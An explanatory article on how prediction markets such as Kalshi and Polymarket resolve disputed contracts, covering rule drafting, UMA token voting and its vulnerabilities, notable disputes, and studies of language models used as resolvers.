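Someone who had bought yes on Polymarket and no on Kalshi, expecting exactly one of them to win, collected $1.74 for the pair, while someone with the opposite pair collected 26 cents. Professional traders buy such pairs whenever the two prices add up to less than $1. They treat the profit as nearly risk-free, but it is safe only if the two resolvers interpret the same word the same way.

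Neither ruling is clearly wrong. Polymarket's fits the literal meaning of "perform", since she was dancing in a televised show. A plain no would also have been defensible, because most viewers asked to list the performers would probably have left her out. Kalshi's compromise reflected this doubt, but it used a market price to fill a gap in the definition. Settling at a price also gives traders a reason to move that price. A sentence in the criteria on whether dancing without singing counts would have been much better than either ruling.

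### Clarifying the rules while people are trading

A platform that notices a gap in the resolution criteria before the event can issue a clarification, which settles honest doubt but also shifts money between traders. Suppose traders hold a million yes shares and a million no shares, and a clarification raises the chance of a yes ruling from 50% to 90%. Each yes share gains about 40 cents and each no share loses as much, so the clarification transfers about $400,000 from no holders to yes holders.

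Freezing the text when the question opens lets traders know what they are buying. Nobody gains by lobbying the staff, and an employee can't tip off a friend about the next announcement. It also gives the drafter a reason to get the text right the first time.

But freezing the text doesn't fill a gap in it. If the rules don't specify whether dancing counts, the resolver will eventually have to decide, and the same money will change hands then. An early answer at least lets later traders know what they are betting on, and it comes before anyone knows which side it will favor. If Kalshi had announced in January that dancing did not count, few people would have accused it of choosing a winner. Polymarket's note on Venezuela was a fair reading of the contract, but it came after US forces had seized Maduro, when everyone could see who would lose by it.

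A platform sometimes has to change a contract's wording while the market is open. In August 2026 the flight-tracking service FlightAware sued Kalshi for using its name and data to settle contracts on flight cancellations, then dropped the suit a day later. Kalshi kept the market open but reworded the contract to remove FlightAware's name, according to *Kalshi Notches Another Legal Win as Feds Step Up Jurisdictional Defense* (2026). A strict freeze on the wording would have forced the exchange to choose between cancelling everyone's trades and relying on a source that was suing it.

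The timing and kind of change matter more than whether the platform allows changes. A clarification that chooses between two reasonable readings does little harm and prevents a dispute if it comes before the event that would make the two readings give different results. The platform should halt trading, publish the clarification to everyone at once and bar its staff from trading on it. After the event, the same clarification is a ruling, so the platform should give reasons and allow objections. If the new text contradicts the old, the platform is replacing the question and would do better to close the original and open a new one.

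### Precedent

Resolvers can also fill gaps in the criteria by following precedent. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* collects the unwritten rules behind past decisions on Polymarket's contracts. UMA's voters made those decisions, but a staff committee faces the same choices.

Some precedents are common sense. Polymarket had ruled that Elon Musk joined DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office, so a later contract on whether he would leave could not resolve to no on the ground that he had never formally been a member. Other precedents would surprise most people. In a contract on whether another commercial airliner would be evacuated before March, someone proposed no just after midnight Eastern Time on March 1. The proposal was premature because the US aviation regulator records incidents in local time, and it was still February in Hawaii for another five hours.

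Precedent makes rulings easier to predict for people who know it. Anyone who doesn't is in much the same position as Kalshi's customers who had read only the summary, because they haven't read part of the contract. According to the guide, its precedents supplement the written criteria and don't override them, and a market's clear intent prevails over a strictly literal reading. Giving priority to intent leaves the resolver a lot of discretion. Metaculus instead keeps to the text where it can.

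The precedents aren't always consistent. Two contracts from 2025, one on the Detroit Grand Prix and one on the Democratic nomination for mayor of New York, both allowed a consensus of credible reporting to settle the result. Voters insisted on waiting for official confirmation from the racing series in the first case, but news reports were enough in the second. The guide criticizes this inconsistency, although more caution may be justified in motor racing, where officials sometimes change the result after reviewing a race. If that was the reason for waiting, the racing contract should have stated it.

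A precedent is most useful when it is written into the next contract. For earthquakes, the guide describes a 24-hour wait for revisions to the recorded magnitude, and a grace period of about a week for an earthquake missing from the official list. Two sentences in the criteria could state both rules, so traders would not need to study old disputes.

### Resolution councils

No published source or definition can settle some questions, such as what share of people's 2023 work AI will have automated by 2035. A resolver would have to estimate how many hours the same output takes in 2035, and decide whether a restaurant's ordering screen replaces a waiter or only part of what a waiter does. Such a question can go to a resolution council named in advance, whose estimate becomes the answer.

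The drafter has to settle more than the names:

1. who replaces a member who dies, resigns or takes a job with a company that the question concerns;
2. what evidence the members must look at, and whether they may commission research;
3. whether they vote separately before they talk to one another;
4. how to combine their answers, for instance by majority for yes-or-no questions and by the median for numbers;
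5. what they publish, and what happens if too few of them respond.

A council lets people ask questions that a strict drafter would have to drop or replace with something narrower and less interesting. But forecasters are then predicting the opinions of particular people. If they know that two of the three members are skeptical of AI, they should lower their forecasts, whatever they believe about the labor market. A council also adds little when it will know no more than the forecasters do. In 2035 it can look back and estimate how much work has changed, but its estimate of how likely a disaster had been would be just another forecast.

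Little is known about whether two councils would reach the same answer. No one seems to have published an experiment that gave separate panels the same forecasting question and evidence. The credit committees often vote unanimously, but their members discuss the case first, so the votes don't show how much they would have agreed if they had decided separately. Different platforms' rulings on the same event are also weak evidence, because their contracts are usually worded differently.

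The closest experiment comes from academic publishing. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS had two separate committees judge the same 166 papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Accepting papers at random at about the same rate would have produced disagreement on roughly 35%. In a 2021 repeat with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%. Most councils should be more consistent than this, because judging whether an event occurred is less subjective than judging whether a paper is good enough, although the questions platforms refer to councils are unusually subjective.

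Larger panels should agree with each other more often than smaller ones. If each member independently had an 80% chance of choosing the reading that most experts would choose, two individuals would agree 68% of the time, two panels of three 81%, and two panels of five 89%. Real members are not independent, though, since the same platform picks them and they may have read the same articles. Five people from one research circle could agree among themselves almost every time and still disagree with five people from another.

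A platform could easily measure how much the choice of panel members affects the answer. It could give two panels the same file on thirty finished questions, have them work separately, and count how often their answers differ. Until a platform does this, forecasters should treat the choice of members as a source of uncertainty.

### Accountability and conflicts of interest

Kota credits Kalshi's arrangement with speed and clear accountability, but criticizes it for relying on one organization and for not scaling to thousands of simultaneous markets. The Khamenei case supports both of the strengths. Kalshi ruled quickly, although it was slow to stop trading, and it was an identifiable, regulated company that plaintiffs could sue and that had enough money to reimburse people.

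The same case shows why relying on one organization is uncomfortable. Kalshi wrote the rule and the summary that left part of it out, promoted the market, collected the fees, decided when to stop trading and chose the settlement price. It also had a reputation to protect, since an exchange that paid people $1 a share for a killing would have been in serious trouble in Washington. Kalshi may have made each decision in good faith, but nobody outside the company checked them before it paid out.

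The credit committees offer a partial remedy because their votes are public and some close cases go to outsiders, but the members' own firms trade the swaps. A 2024 review that the industry association commissioned from the law firm Linklaters recommended adding independent members and explaining more of the decisions. Both ideas would suit a prediction exchange. Staff could keep ruling on football scores and inflation figures. When a contested ruling would move more than, say, $1 million, three outsiders with no positions on the exchange could review it and publish their reasons before anyone is paid. Traders in a small fraction of markets would wait a few days longer for their money, which seems better than a class action.

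## Letting token holders vote on disputed outcomes

On Polymarket's international site, staff write the rules and issue clarifications, but holders of UMA tokens, which anyone can buy, decide disputed outcomes. On the company's separate US site, staff decide them, according to PolymarketGuide, an independent guide.

A vote by outsiders avoids one complaint against Kalshi, that the same company writes the contract, collects the fees and picks the winner. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, explains that Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022 and that outsourcing disputes also helped it argue that it was a decentralized offshore platform beyond the CFTC's reach. But the voters can trade on Polymarket too, so the vote may only shift the conflict of interest from the company to them.

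### From proposal to vote

UMA calls its system an optimistic oracle because it presumes that proposed answers are correct. The documentation from Polymarket and UMA describes these steps:

1. A proposer submits an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. If the answer stands, the proposer gets the bond back plus a small reward.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the answer by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market pays out.
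3. After a first dispute, a second round opens with a new proposal and a new two-hour window. UMA's voters still rule on the first proposal, but OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026) explains that their ruling settles only the old round and has no effect on the market.
4. After a second dispute, traders and voters have 24 to 48 hours to argue and post evidence on UMA's Discord server.
5. Voters then have 24 hours to submit their answers in scrambled form and another 24 hours to reveal them.
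6. An answer wins if at least 5 million tokens took part in the vote and 65% of all staked tokens backed the same answer. Otherwise the question rolls over to another round. After four failed rounds, UMA can delete it.

A disputed market takes four to six days to resolve. Polymarket still uses the two-dispute procedure. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* describes a December 2026 contract that reached its final review after traders challenged two "yes" proposals.

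According to UMA's *FAQs*, a successful challenger gets back their own bond and half of the proposer's, while an unsuccessful one loses their bond. With a $750 bond, someone with no position in the market would gain $375 or lose $750, so challenging is worthwhile only if they are more than two-thirds sure of winning. Someone with 10,000 shares that would otherwise be worthless risks the same bond for a chance at $10,000, so a 7% chance of success is enough. The bond therefore discourages careless challenges by bystanders but does little to deter large traders.

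Voters have to stake their tokens by locking them in the voting system. Under the rules in UMA's *DVM 2.0*, all stakers receive new tokens at a fixed rate however they vote, recently about 16% to 21% a year. Voters lose 0.1% of their stake each time they miss a vote or choose an answer other than the winning one, even if their answer was correct. The voters who chose the winning answer share the tokens that others lose.

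Suppose 20 million tokens vote and 95% of them agree. A dissenter with 10,000 tokens loses 10. Together, the dissenters lose 1,000 tokens, and a winning voter with 10,000 tokens receives about half a token.

These penalties are small individually, but they add up for people who don't vote. UMA set the rate in 2023 so that, given how often it had held votes until then, someone who never voted would lose about as much as they earned from staking. Disputes have since become far more common. Chepkova reports that more than 1,150 markets went to arbitration between January and mid-May 2026. If half of them reached a vote, a staker who missed every vote would have lost about 44% of their tokens in under five months.

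Few people want to study several disputes a day, so stakers have good reason to delegate their votes. Cross reports in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* that UMA.rocks, a service that pools voting power and votes automatically, was offering 21.12% a year to people who delegated to it. A penalty meant to encourage participation has probably helped to concentrate the decisions among fewer voters.

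### Paying people to agree

UMA has no answer key to check votes against. Its design relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whichever answer stands out. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York with no prior arrangement, many chose Grand Central Station at noon.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied this idea to data in *SchellingCoin* (2014). Participants would each submit a figure in secret, such as the price of ether in dollars, and reveal it later. A program would sort the figures and pay everyone whose figure fell between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A liar would earn nothing unless many others told a similar lie, and the true price is the easiest number for strangers to converge on.

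With a yes-or-no question, however, a vote that rewards agreement has two stable outcomes. If everyone expects a yes, voting yes pays best, and the same goes for no. The correct answer wins only if each voter expects the others to choose it.

They often will, because the facts are the one thing every voter can look up. But an earlier ruling, a note from Polymarket or the known opinion of a large holder can stand out more than the facts, especially when the facts are ambiguous. Secret voting prevents people from copying one another's votes, but they can still read one another's arguments on Discord beforehand. Cross quotes a trader who thinks disputes are often a contest to guess how the largest blocs will vote.

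### A bribe that the briber never has to pay

In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Buterin described a way to exploit payments for voting with the majority, and credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is no and each voter earns $10 for matching the majority. An attacker sets up an automatic contract that promises $11 to anyone who votes yes and ends up in the minority.

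| Vote | Payoff if most others vote no | Payoff if most others vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| No | $10 | $0 |
| Yes, without the bribe | $0 | $10 |
| Yes, with the bribe | $11 | $10 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter earns more by voting yes, however the others vote. If all the voters reason this way, yes wins, and the attacker pays nothing because no yes voter is in the minority.

The attacker needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,000 voters, the bill could reach almost $5,500 if the plan narrowly failed. The voters could try to force that payout by agreeing that 501 of them will vote no while 499 vote yes and collect the bribe. But each of the 501 would earn more by switching sides, so the agreement is fragile.

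A small bribe could outweigh UMA's penalties for wrong votes. In July 2025 all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. With roughly 88 million in circulation, each was worth about $1.08. The ten largest voters held 6.5 million tokens, about 30% of the average turnout, so a typical vote involved around 22 million tokens, worth about $23 million. The penalty on all of them for one wrong vote was about $23,000. An attacker who promised voters slightly more than that in total could in theory have reversed their incentives.

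The attack would be harder in practice. It works best if many voters hear about it, but then Polymarket and the other traders would hear about it too. Voters may also care about being right, or about how a false ruling would affect the value of their tokens. UMA acknowledges the penalties are small and says the "real security" comes from the loss token holders would suffer if the system became corrupt.

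### What it costs to corrupt the vote

UMA's original security condition was that buying 51% of the tokens had to cost more than anyone could gain by corrupting the vote. If the sums at stake grew too large, UMA could charge the contracts it served and use the fees to buy tokens, which would push up their price. Some link of this kind is necessary because more betting on Polymarket doesn't by itself raise the token's price.

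The FAQs now put the requirement at 65% of all UMA tokens. That overstates the protection, because the rule requires only 65% of the *staked* tokens. An attacker who holds T tokens, each of which loses d dollars in value after a corrupt ruling, loses Td. If the attacker also bought N shares of the false answer at a price of s, they gain N(1 − s). The system is safe from that attacker if

Td > N(1 − s)

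If nearly all the staked tokens voted, an outsider would have needed to buy and stake about 40 million more to control 65% of the enlarged stake. At July 2025 prices, those tokens would have cost $44 million, before counting how much buying nearly half the supply would raise the price. The attacker could resell them, but only after a one-week lock-up during which the price would probably fall. If it halved, the loss would be $22 million. To recover that, the attacker would need more than 27 million shares bought at 20 cents each, and few markets could supply that many. A takeover by an outsider therefore looks unprofitable except perhaps in the very largest markets.

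Existing holders could corrupt a ruling much more cheaply because they already own the tokens. Together they would need about 14 million of the 22 million tokens, a stake worth $15 million. If a questionable ruling lowered the token's price by 5%, they would lose about $760,000. A group with 950,000 shares bought at 20 cents would break even, and would profit from any additional shares. They could reduce the loss by betting against the token on a futures exchange, or by corrupting several rulings in the same voting round.

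How far the token's price falls depends on how obvious the corruption is. If UMA's voters ruled that the wrong team had won the Super Bowl, the token might become worthless. If they chose the less natural reading of a badly written contract, the price might not move. The economic security is therefore strongest for clear questions, which seldom need a vote, and weakest for ambiguous ones.

Neither UMA's $95 million value nor the $242 million traded on whether Zelensky would wear a suit belongs in the condition, though critics often made the cruder comparison between them. Trading volume counts a share every time it changes hands, while a corrupt voter can gain only on the shares they hold at the end. The $95 million includes every token, even those that nobody has staked.

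### Augur's threat to split the token

Augur, a blockchain prediction market that opened in 2018, also paid token holders to report outcomes, but it made a persistent dispute much more expensive. Each challenge required a larger bond than the last. If a bond reached 2.5% of all the tokens, Augur would split into separate copies, one for each possible answer, and holders would have 60 days to move their tokens into one of them, without being able to move them back. The disputed market would pay out according to the copy that attracted the most tokens.

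Attackers who own most of the tokens can move them into the copy where the false answer is official and win the disputed market. But traders will be able to see that this copy recorded a false outcome, and they can move to the copy with the true answer, where the attackers have no tokens. If they do, the attackers' tokens lose most of their value. By contrast, UMA voters who force through a false answer keep the same token as everyone else.

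The threat of splitting is better suited to deterring obvious lies than to interpreting unclear contracts. It would not compensate the traders in the disputed market, since their money can only go to one copy. A split would also disrupt every other market on the platform just to settle what counts as a suit. Holders might well have sincerely disagreed on that question, and the smaller group would have ended up with nearly worthless tokens.

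### The Ukraine mineral deal

In early 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine for a share of its mineral wealth. The two presidents had planned to sign an agreement on February 28, but the signing fell through after they argued in front of reporters in the Oval Office. Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a deal before April. In late March the governments still had no agreement, and yes shares were trading at under 10 cents.

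UMA's voters ruled yes. The market had drawn about $7 million in trading, according to DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute*. The two governments did not sign a minerals agreement until April 30.

Unlike most disputes in this area, this one looks like a plain error. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its own clarification and its users' expectations. It said, "This is not a part of the future we want to build", and promised better systems and monitoring. But it refused to issue refunds, saying the market itself had not failed.

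Traders disagreed about the cause. A blockchain researcher alleged that one large holder had used three accounts to cast 5 million tokens, about a quarter of the vote. Others blamed carelessness by large holders who voted in every dispute and wanted to avoid the penalty for being in the minority.

A quarter of the vote could not have decided the outcome alone, so the allegation explains only part of what happened. Other voters must have held the same bet, failed to check the facts, or expected the large holder's side to win and joined it. Those who joined the expected winner need not have been dishonest, because a system that pays voters to match the majority rewards them for doing so even when the majority is wrong.

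### Zelensky's suit

Zelensky had worn military-style clothing since Russia's full-scale invasion, in solidarity with Ukrainian soldiers. When he visited the White House in February, a television correspondent criticized him for not wearing a suit, and people began to bet on when he would. On May 22 Polymarket opened a contract on whether he would wear one before July.

On June 24, Zelenskyy arrived at the NATO summit in The Hague in a black jacket with matching trousers and a collared shirt, but no tie. UMA's voters had ruled in May that a similar outfit he wore was not a suit. Most news outlets that covered the June outfit called it a suit, DL News reports. So did a community-run Polymarket account, which 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit* quotes as saying "President Zelenskyy in a suit last night."

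Holders of yes shares argued that press reports had already decided the outcome, because the contract relied on a consensus of credible reporting. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, said that the voters' own opinions about the jacket were irrelevant. Holders of no shares replied that the jacket was more stylized than an ordinary suit jacket, and that UMA had already ruled on a very similar outfit.

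On July 1 a proposer submitted yes, and someone disputed it. More disputes followed, and after nine days UMA's process produced a final ruling of no. By then, total trading had reached $242 million, more than 57% of it in the last six days. DL News had put the figure at $14 million when it first reported the dispute. Photographs already showed what Zelensky had worn, so the late traders were mostly betting on how the voters would rule.

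A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people would not think of it as one. That is a good reason to call the contract ambiguous if the test was the ordinary meaning of "suit", though the case for "yes" was stronger if the test was what the press reported.

Voters may have ruled "no" because they agreed with the earlier decision, or because they expected other voters to follow it, whatever they thought of the clothes. Both motives produce the same vote, so it is impossible to tell from the ruling alone which was more common, or whether holders of "no" shares influenced the result. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, said there was no evidence of manipulation, and The Defiant found no proof of it either.

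### Telling bad faith from bad wording

Some disputes would occur even if no voter had a bet. When a contract doesn't define "suit", careful readers can agree on the facts and still disagree about how the contract should resolve, and better drafting would help. Readers can also agree on what a contract requires but weigh conflicting reports differently, in which case an independent panel would be more useful than new wording. Neither remedy does much to stop voters from knowingly choosing a wrong answer because it is profitable.

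The Wall Street Journal looked for that third kind of voter in 2026 by using public blockchain records to match votes with bets. Chepkova reports that at least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and that in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. Readon's *Strange Judges* puts the number of such disputes at more than 300.

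These are minimum estimates, because a trader who wants to hide a link can use a separate wallet. They also give little indication of how many rulings the interested voters changed, because one person with 50 tokens and a $20 bet is enough to put a dispute among the 300. A more informative study would compare people's votes with their bets, then remove the interested votes and count how many questions still reached the required 65%.

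Trading records are also hard to interpret, because someone who is good at predicting UMA's rulings would have the same record as someone who helps to make them. DL News found that members of Poly Alpha, a Discord trading group, rarely lost money in the disputed markets it examined. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven of those markets. Kylasa denied wrongdoing and said that members often disagreed about outcomes.

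Lambur argues that token holders have a strong reason to protect the system because they want their tokens to rise in value. He has also said that voters tend to distrust people with large positions in ambiguous markets. His first argument is weak for a voter whose bets are large relative to their tokens. In July 2025, 1% of UMA's supply was worth about $950,000. A voter with that many tokens who stood to win $100,000 from a false ruling would profit unless the ruling lowered the token's price by more than about 10%.

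A former member of the UMA.rocks committee, known as Scout, offered a different defense, telling the Journal that the alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". He admitted that he regularly voted on contracts he had bet on. The group had removed him after allegations of manipulation, which he denied.

He has a point about knowledge, since the people who follow a contract most closely often have money on it. But courts use such knowledge by letting interested parties present evidence to a judge or jury with no stake in the case. UMA already has a place for traders to argue, and their knowledge doesn't mean they should also vote.

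Most rulings are probably sound. The best language models that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with UMA in nearly 90% of disputed markets. But a system that gets most cases right can still be unsafe for someone with a large position in an ambiguous market. In July, Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* on a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

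### A few large wallets

Bloomberg found that nine wallets accounted for roughly half of all UMA tokens used to vote on Polymarket outcomes over three years. According to Cross, these wallets almost always voted together and on the winning side. Dina (2026) also reports, in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*, that nine holders have half the voting power. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets controlled more than 50% of the vote in most disputes.

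The Defiant's July 2025 figure for the top ten was only about 30% of average turnout. Concentration may have increased since then, but the three analyses cover different periods and may use different definitions of a large voter. The number of people also can't be inferred from the number of wallets, because one person can own several wallets and one pool can vote for hundreds of people.

If nine wallets hold half the staked tokens and vote together, no answer can reach 65% without them. They still need another 15 percentage points to win, but the other voters know how the nine are likely to vote and are penalized if they vote for the losing answer. The nine wallets could therefore win every vote even if their owners aren't especially good at finding the truth.

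UMA.rocks has drawn the most criticism. The professional trader Domer called it UMA's largest and most influential voter and said that its decision-makers had money on the markets they ruled on. Readon reports that it has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes. It could still be the largest voter if no other voter has a bigger share, but 8% is far from a controlling share.

A lopsided vote is weak evidence that the result is correct. In the vote on whether Strategy had sold bitcoin before the deadline, 98.6% of the 607 voters chose no, and the largest wallet held 3.11 million tokens. If each voter had an independent 60% chance of reading the contract correctly, the majority would almost certainly be right, but it would include only about 60% of voters. Near-unanimity means either that the question was easy or that the voters were all responding to something they had in common.

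The question was difficult. After the company disclosed its sale of 32 bitcoin, the price of yes shares rose to 81 cents. Polymarket then posted a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and the price fell almost to zero. Traders evidently expected voters to follow the note, and the voters did. The 98.6% vote reflects how clearly Polymarket had indicated its preferred reading, and the result would probably have been similar if that reading had been wrong.

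One trader, willo2, said he lost $500,000 in that market. He and others argued that the note had changed the contract and that UMA's voters might have ruled yes without it. Polymarket's documentation says that a clarification "cannot change the fundamental intent of the question". It tells voters to consider clarifications but not what to do if they think one breaks this rule. Voters ignored a clarification in the mineral deal case and followed one in the Strategy case, so traders can't be sure whether voters will follow the contract or the note.

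### What the reforms fix

In August 2025, UMA's token holders approved its main reform, which restricts who can propose answers. The vote passed on August 6. According to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025), the first list of approved proposers had 37 addresses. These belonged to employees of Polymarket and Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with over 95% accuracy. Polymarket's documentation still describes proposing as open to anyone, but users who aren't on the list now have to ask someone who is to submit an answer. Anyone can still dispute it.

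Limiting who can propose outcomes mainly deals with premature proposals, such as naming the winner of a game that hasn't finished. Under the old system, a careless proposal could delay payment by up to four days. Disputes fell sharply after the change took effect, but the number has risen again as Polymarket has grown. Chepkova reports that by mid-May 2026, more markets had gone to arbitration that year than in all of 2025. The limit doesn't change who votes, so it would not have prevented a corrupt ruling on the mineral deal. Some critics wanted clearer contract rules instead.

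Polymarket resolves its up-or-down contracts with automatic price feeds instead of a vote. The same data always produce the same result, but price feeds cannot resolve questions such as whether a politician wore a suit.

A larger change gives Polymarket and UMA more control over the process. In July 2026, the security firm OpenZeppelin audited a new contract that connects UMA's oracle to version 2 of Polymarket's market contracts. UMA's staff open each request for an answer, and designated managers can change the bond, the challenge window and the list of people allowed to propose answers. The contract also keeps a permanent record of every clarification, which will help traders establish what the rules said and when, though not whether a clarification was fair.

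The auditors assumed that everyone with special permissions was honest and competent. They also noted that the program doesn't limit how long a market can remain unresolved. If UMA's process gets stuck, Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator can enter a result. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket NegRiskAdapter Audit* describes a similar emergency power for approved accounts, which applies to groups of contracts in which exactly one answer should win. PolymarketGuide adds that Polymarket can step in when repeated failed votes cause problems. These powers sensibly protect against technical failures, but traders still depend on the company's staff.

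Polymarket and UMA had also planned to improve or replace the voting system with help from Eigen Labs, another blockchain company. Its founder told Bloomberg in 2026 that nobody there had worked on the project for several months because Polymarket was concentrating on expansion. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and said improvements are coming.

A rule against voting on markets in which one has a position would address the conflict directly, but it would be hard to enforce while voters remain anonymous, because a trader could vote from an unconnected wallet. UMA could still exclude tokens from wallets with known links to a trader in the market, or at least publish the result with and without them before anyone is paid. If the two results differed, Polymarket would have good reason to hold the money and send the case to independent reviewers.

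## Letting language models decide outcomes

A language model that decides how a contract resolves has no financial stake in the answer, so it avoids the conflict of interest in UMA's votes. It is also cheap. Kota puts the cost of one such system at about half a cent per question, while an expert with AI assistance needed 13 minutes. But models make mistakes, and people who know that a model will decide the outcome can prepare for it.

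### How a model resolver works

Most designs follow roughly the same steps:

1. A program collects evidence by searching the web or querying a named source.
2. It gives the model the question, the criteria and the evidence.
3. The model returns a ruling, usually with its reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. If confidence is low, or if several models disagree, the program passes the question to another model or to a person.

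UMA (2025) built an early version called the Optimistic Truth Bot. For sports results and asset prices, the bot writes code that fetches the figure directly, and it got 99.3% of those markets right. For most other questions, it searches the web. It got only 72% right on markets about which words someone would say, where it had to find a recording and count words in a poor transcript.

Across more than 3,000 markets, the bot was about 78% accurate. Excluding "too early" and 50–50 outcomes raises that to 95%, and UMA attributes the gap to the bot's caution. If so, the 78% figure makes the bot look worse than it is, because an unnecessary "too early" answer only delays payment.

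One component of the bot compares each answer with the market price. This can catch an invented answer when traders already know the result. In a dispute over wording, though, the price mostly reflects how traders expect the resolver to rule, and anyone who can move the price can influence the check.

### Checking a model's rulings by hand

The resolver that Bosse and colleagues ran in January 2026 used three agents built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, two of which shared a prompt. The agents disagreed on 131 of the 1,499 questions, or 9%, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those questions. The final rulings were 436 yes, 1,058 no and five annulments.

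The expert who checked 100 of these rulings found four errors. The resolver gave the opposite of the correct answer on two questions, with one wrong yes and one wrong no. It should have annulled the other two for lack of data. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The system missed annulments because of its design. The Gemini agents would have annulled nothing on their own, because they tended to accept a search snippet without checking whether the criteria allowed its source. All five annulments came from Opus, which saw only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If all three Gemini agents agreed on an answer to an unanswerable question, no other agent checked it. The expert thought that three of the 100 questions needed annulment, which suggests about 45 in the full set. A separate agent whose only job is to confirm that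 an allowed source contains the required figure would probably catch many of them.

These questions were also unusually well suited to a model resolver, because the question-writing pipeline had already dropped any that an agent could not "very certainly" resolve, and nobody had bet money on the answers.

### Agreement with UMA

Disputed markets should be a harder test. Wen and colleagues took 259 Polymarket markets that had resolved after traders disputed them. They asked five models to rule on each market three times and counted each model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1 matched UMA's ruling in 232 markets, or 89.58%. Alibaba's Qwen Max matched 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched 228, so the order of the top three means little. OpenAI's older GPT-4o matched only 203, or 78%.

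These figures measure agreement with UMA, which is sometimes wrong. In the Ukraine mineral deal market, a model that correctly answered no would have been marked wrong. If UMA ruled incorrectly in 5% of the 259 markets, a model that agreed with it 89.6% of the time could have been right in anywhere from 84.6% to 94.6% of them, depending on how many of UMA's mistakes it repeated.

The models may also have found UMA's decisions online. Wen and colleagues told them to use only information from before each decision, but describe no filter to keep later pages out of the search results. A model that searched for Zelensky's suit could easily have found an article about how the dispute ended. Some of the decisions may also have been in the models' training data.

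Not all 259 markets were hard, either. Many were probably disputed only because someone proposed an outcome before the event was over, and the answer is often obvious afterward. Wen and colleagues describe the typical history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. In such cases the second proposal settled the market, rather than a vote by token holders. A better test would include only markets decided by a vote, limit searches to an archive frozen before the vote, and compare the models' answers with those of an independent panel as well as UMA's.

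### Why three models were barely better than one

A majority vote of three models might be more accurate than a single model that is right 82% of the time. Kota tried this in May 2026 on 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that had closed since May 2025. For each question, all three models read the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine, none published more than a day after the market's resolution date. Two of the models were DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The third came from OpenAI, but the paper calls it GPT-5 nano in the methods and GPT-4o, a different model, in the results.

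Individually they agreed with Kalshi's rulings on 81% to 82% of the questions. (A resolver that always answered no would have scored 59%.) A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are. If each is right with probability p and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct majority is

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.82, this is 0.551 + 0.363, or about 91%. The actual majority scored 82.93%, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised that to 83.43%.

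The models' errors were far from independent. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. All three models were wrong together on 114 questions, when independent errors would have produced about seven, and taking a vote among them could not correct those shared errors.

Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered no. Another was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 by the end of 2025. The search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024, and the models treated the lack of a reported figure as evidence that the index had not risen that high.

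In other cases the evidence was available, but the models interpreted it too strictly. One market was on whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion. All three models identified this but still answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law, which a person would have looked up in a minute.

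Kota's experiment probably overstates how closely the errors of separate resolvers would match, because the models shared their sources. If each model had run its own search, they might not all have missed Powell. A second, different search would probably help more than a fourth model reading the same ten pages.

Even the small gain from voting is uncertain. The weighted vote beat the best single model by 12 questions. Kota calls the difference significant, but the reported tests compare the voting methods only with each other and with debate. The 1,189 questions also came from 703 markets. Counting each market once gives a score of 81.9%, with a 95% interval from 78.9% to 84.6%, which easily includes the single models' scores.

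Accuracy depended much more on a question's subject than on the number of models. The weighted vote was right on 93% of questions about sports, 79% about politics, 66% about cryptocurrency and 58% about companies. Kota also summarizes a 2025 test in which Chainlink's researchers had GPT-4o rule on 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket markets. GPT-4o scored 99.7% on sports and 84.3% on politics. Its main difficulty was telling whether a page described the situation before or after the event.

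### Whether debate makes rulings worse

Kota also had the three models debate. Each model answered alone, then received the other two models' answers and reasons and could revise its answer. The final majority was right on 76.11% of the questions, nearly seven points below the simple vote. Kota attributes this to confidently wrong models that led others to abandon correct answers.

The models did sometimes switch from right to wrong answers during the debate, but this can't account for the gap. They changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, for a net loss of two correct answers. The final scores imply that the OpenAI model was right about 75% of the time before the debate and the other two about 76%, compared with 81% to 82% when they ruled without a debate. Almost all of the gap therefore existed before any model had read another's argument.

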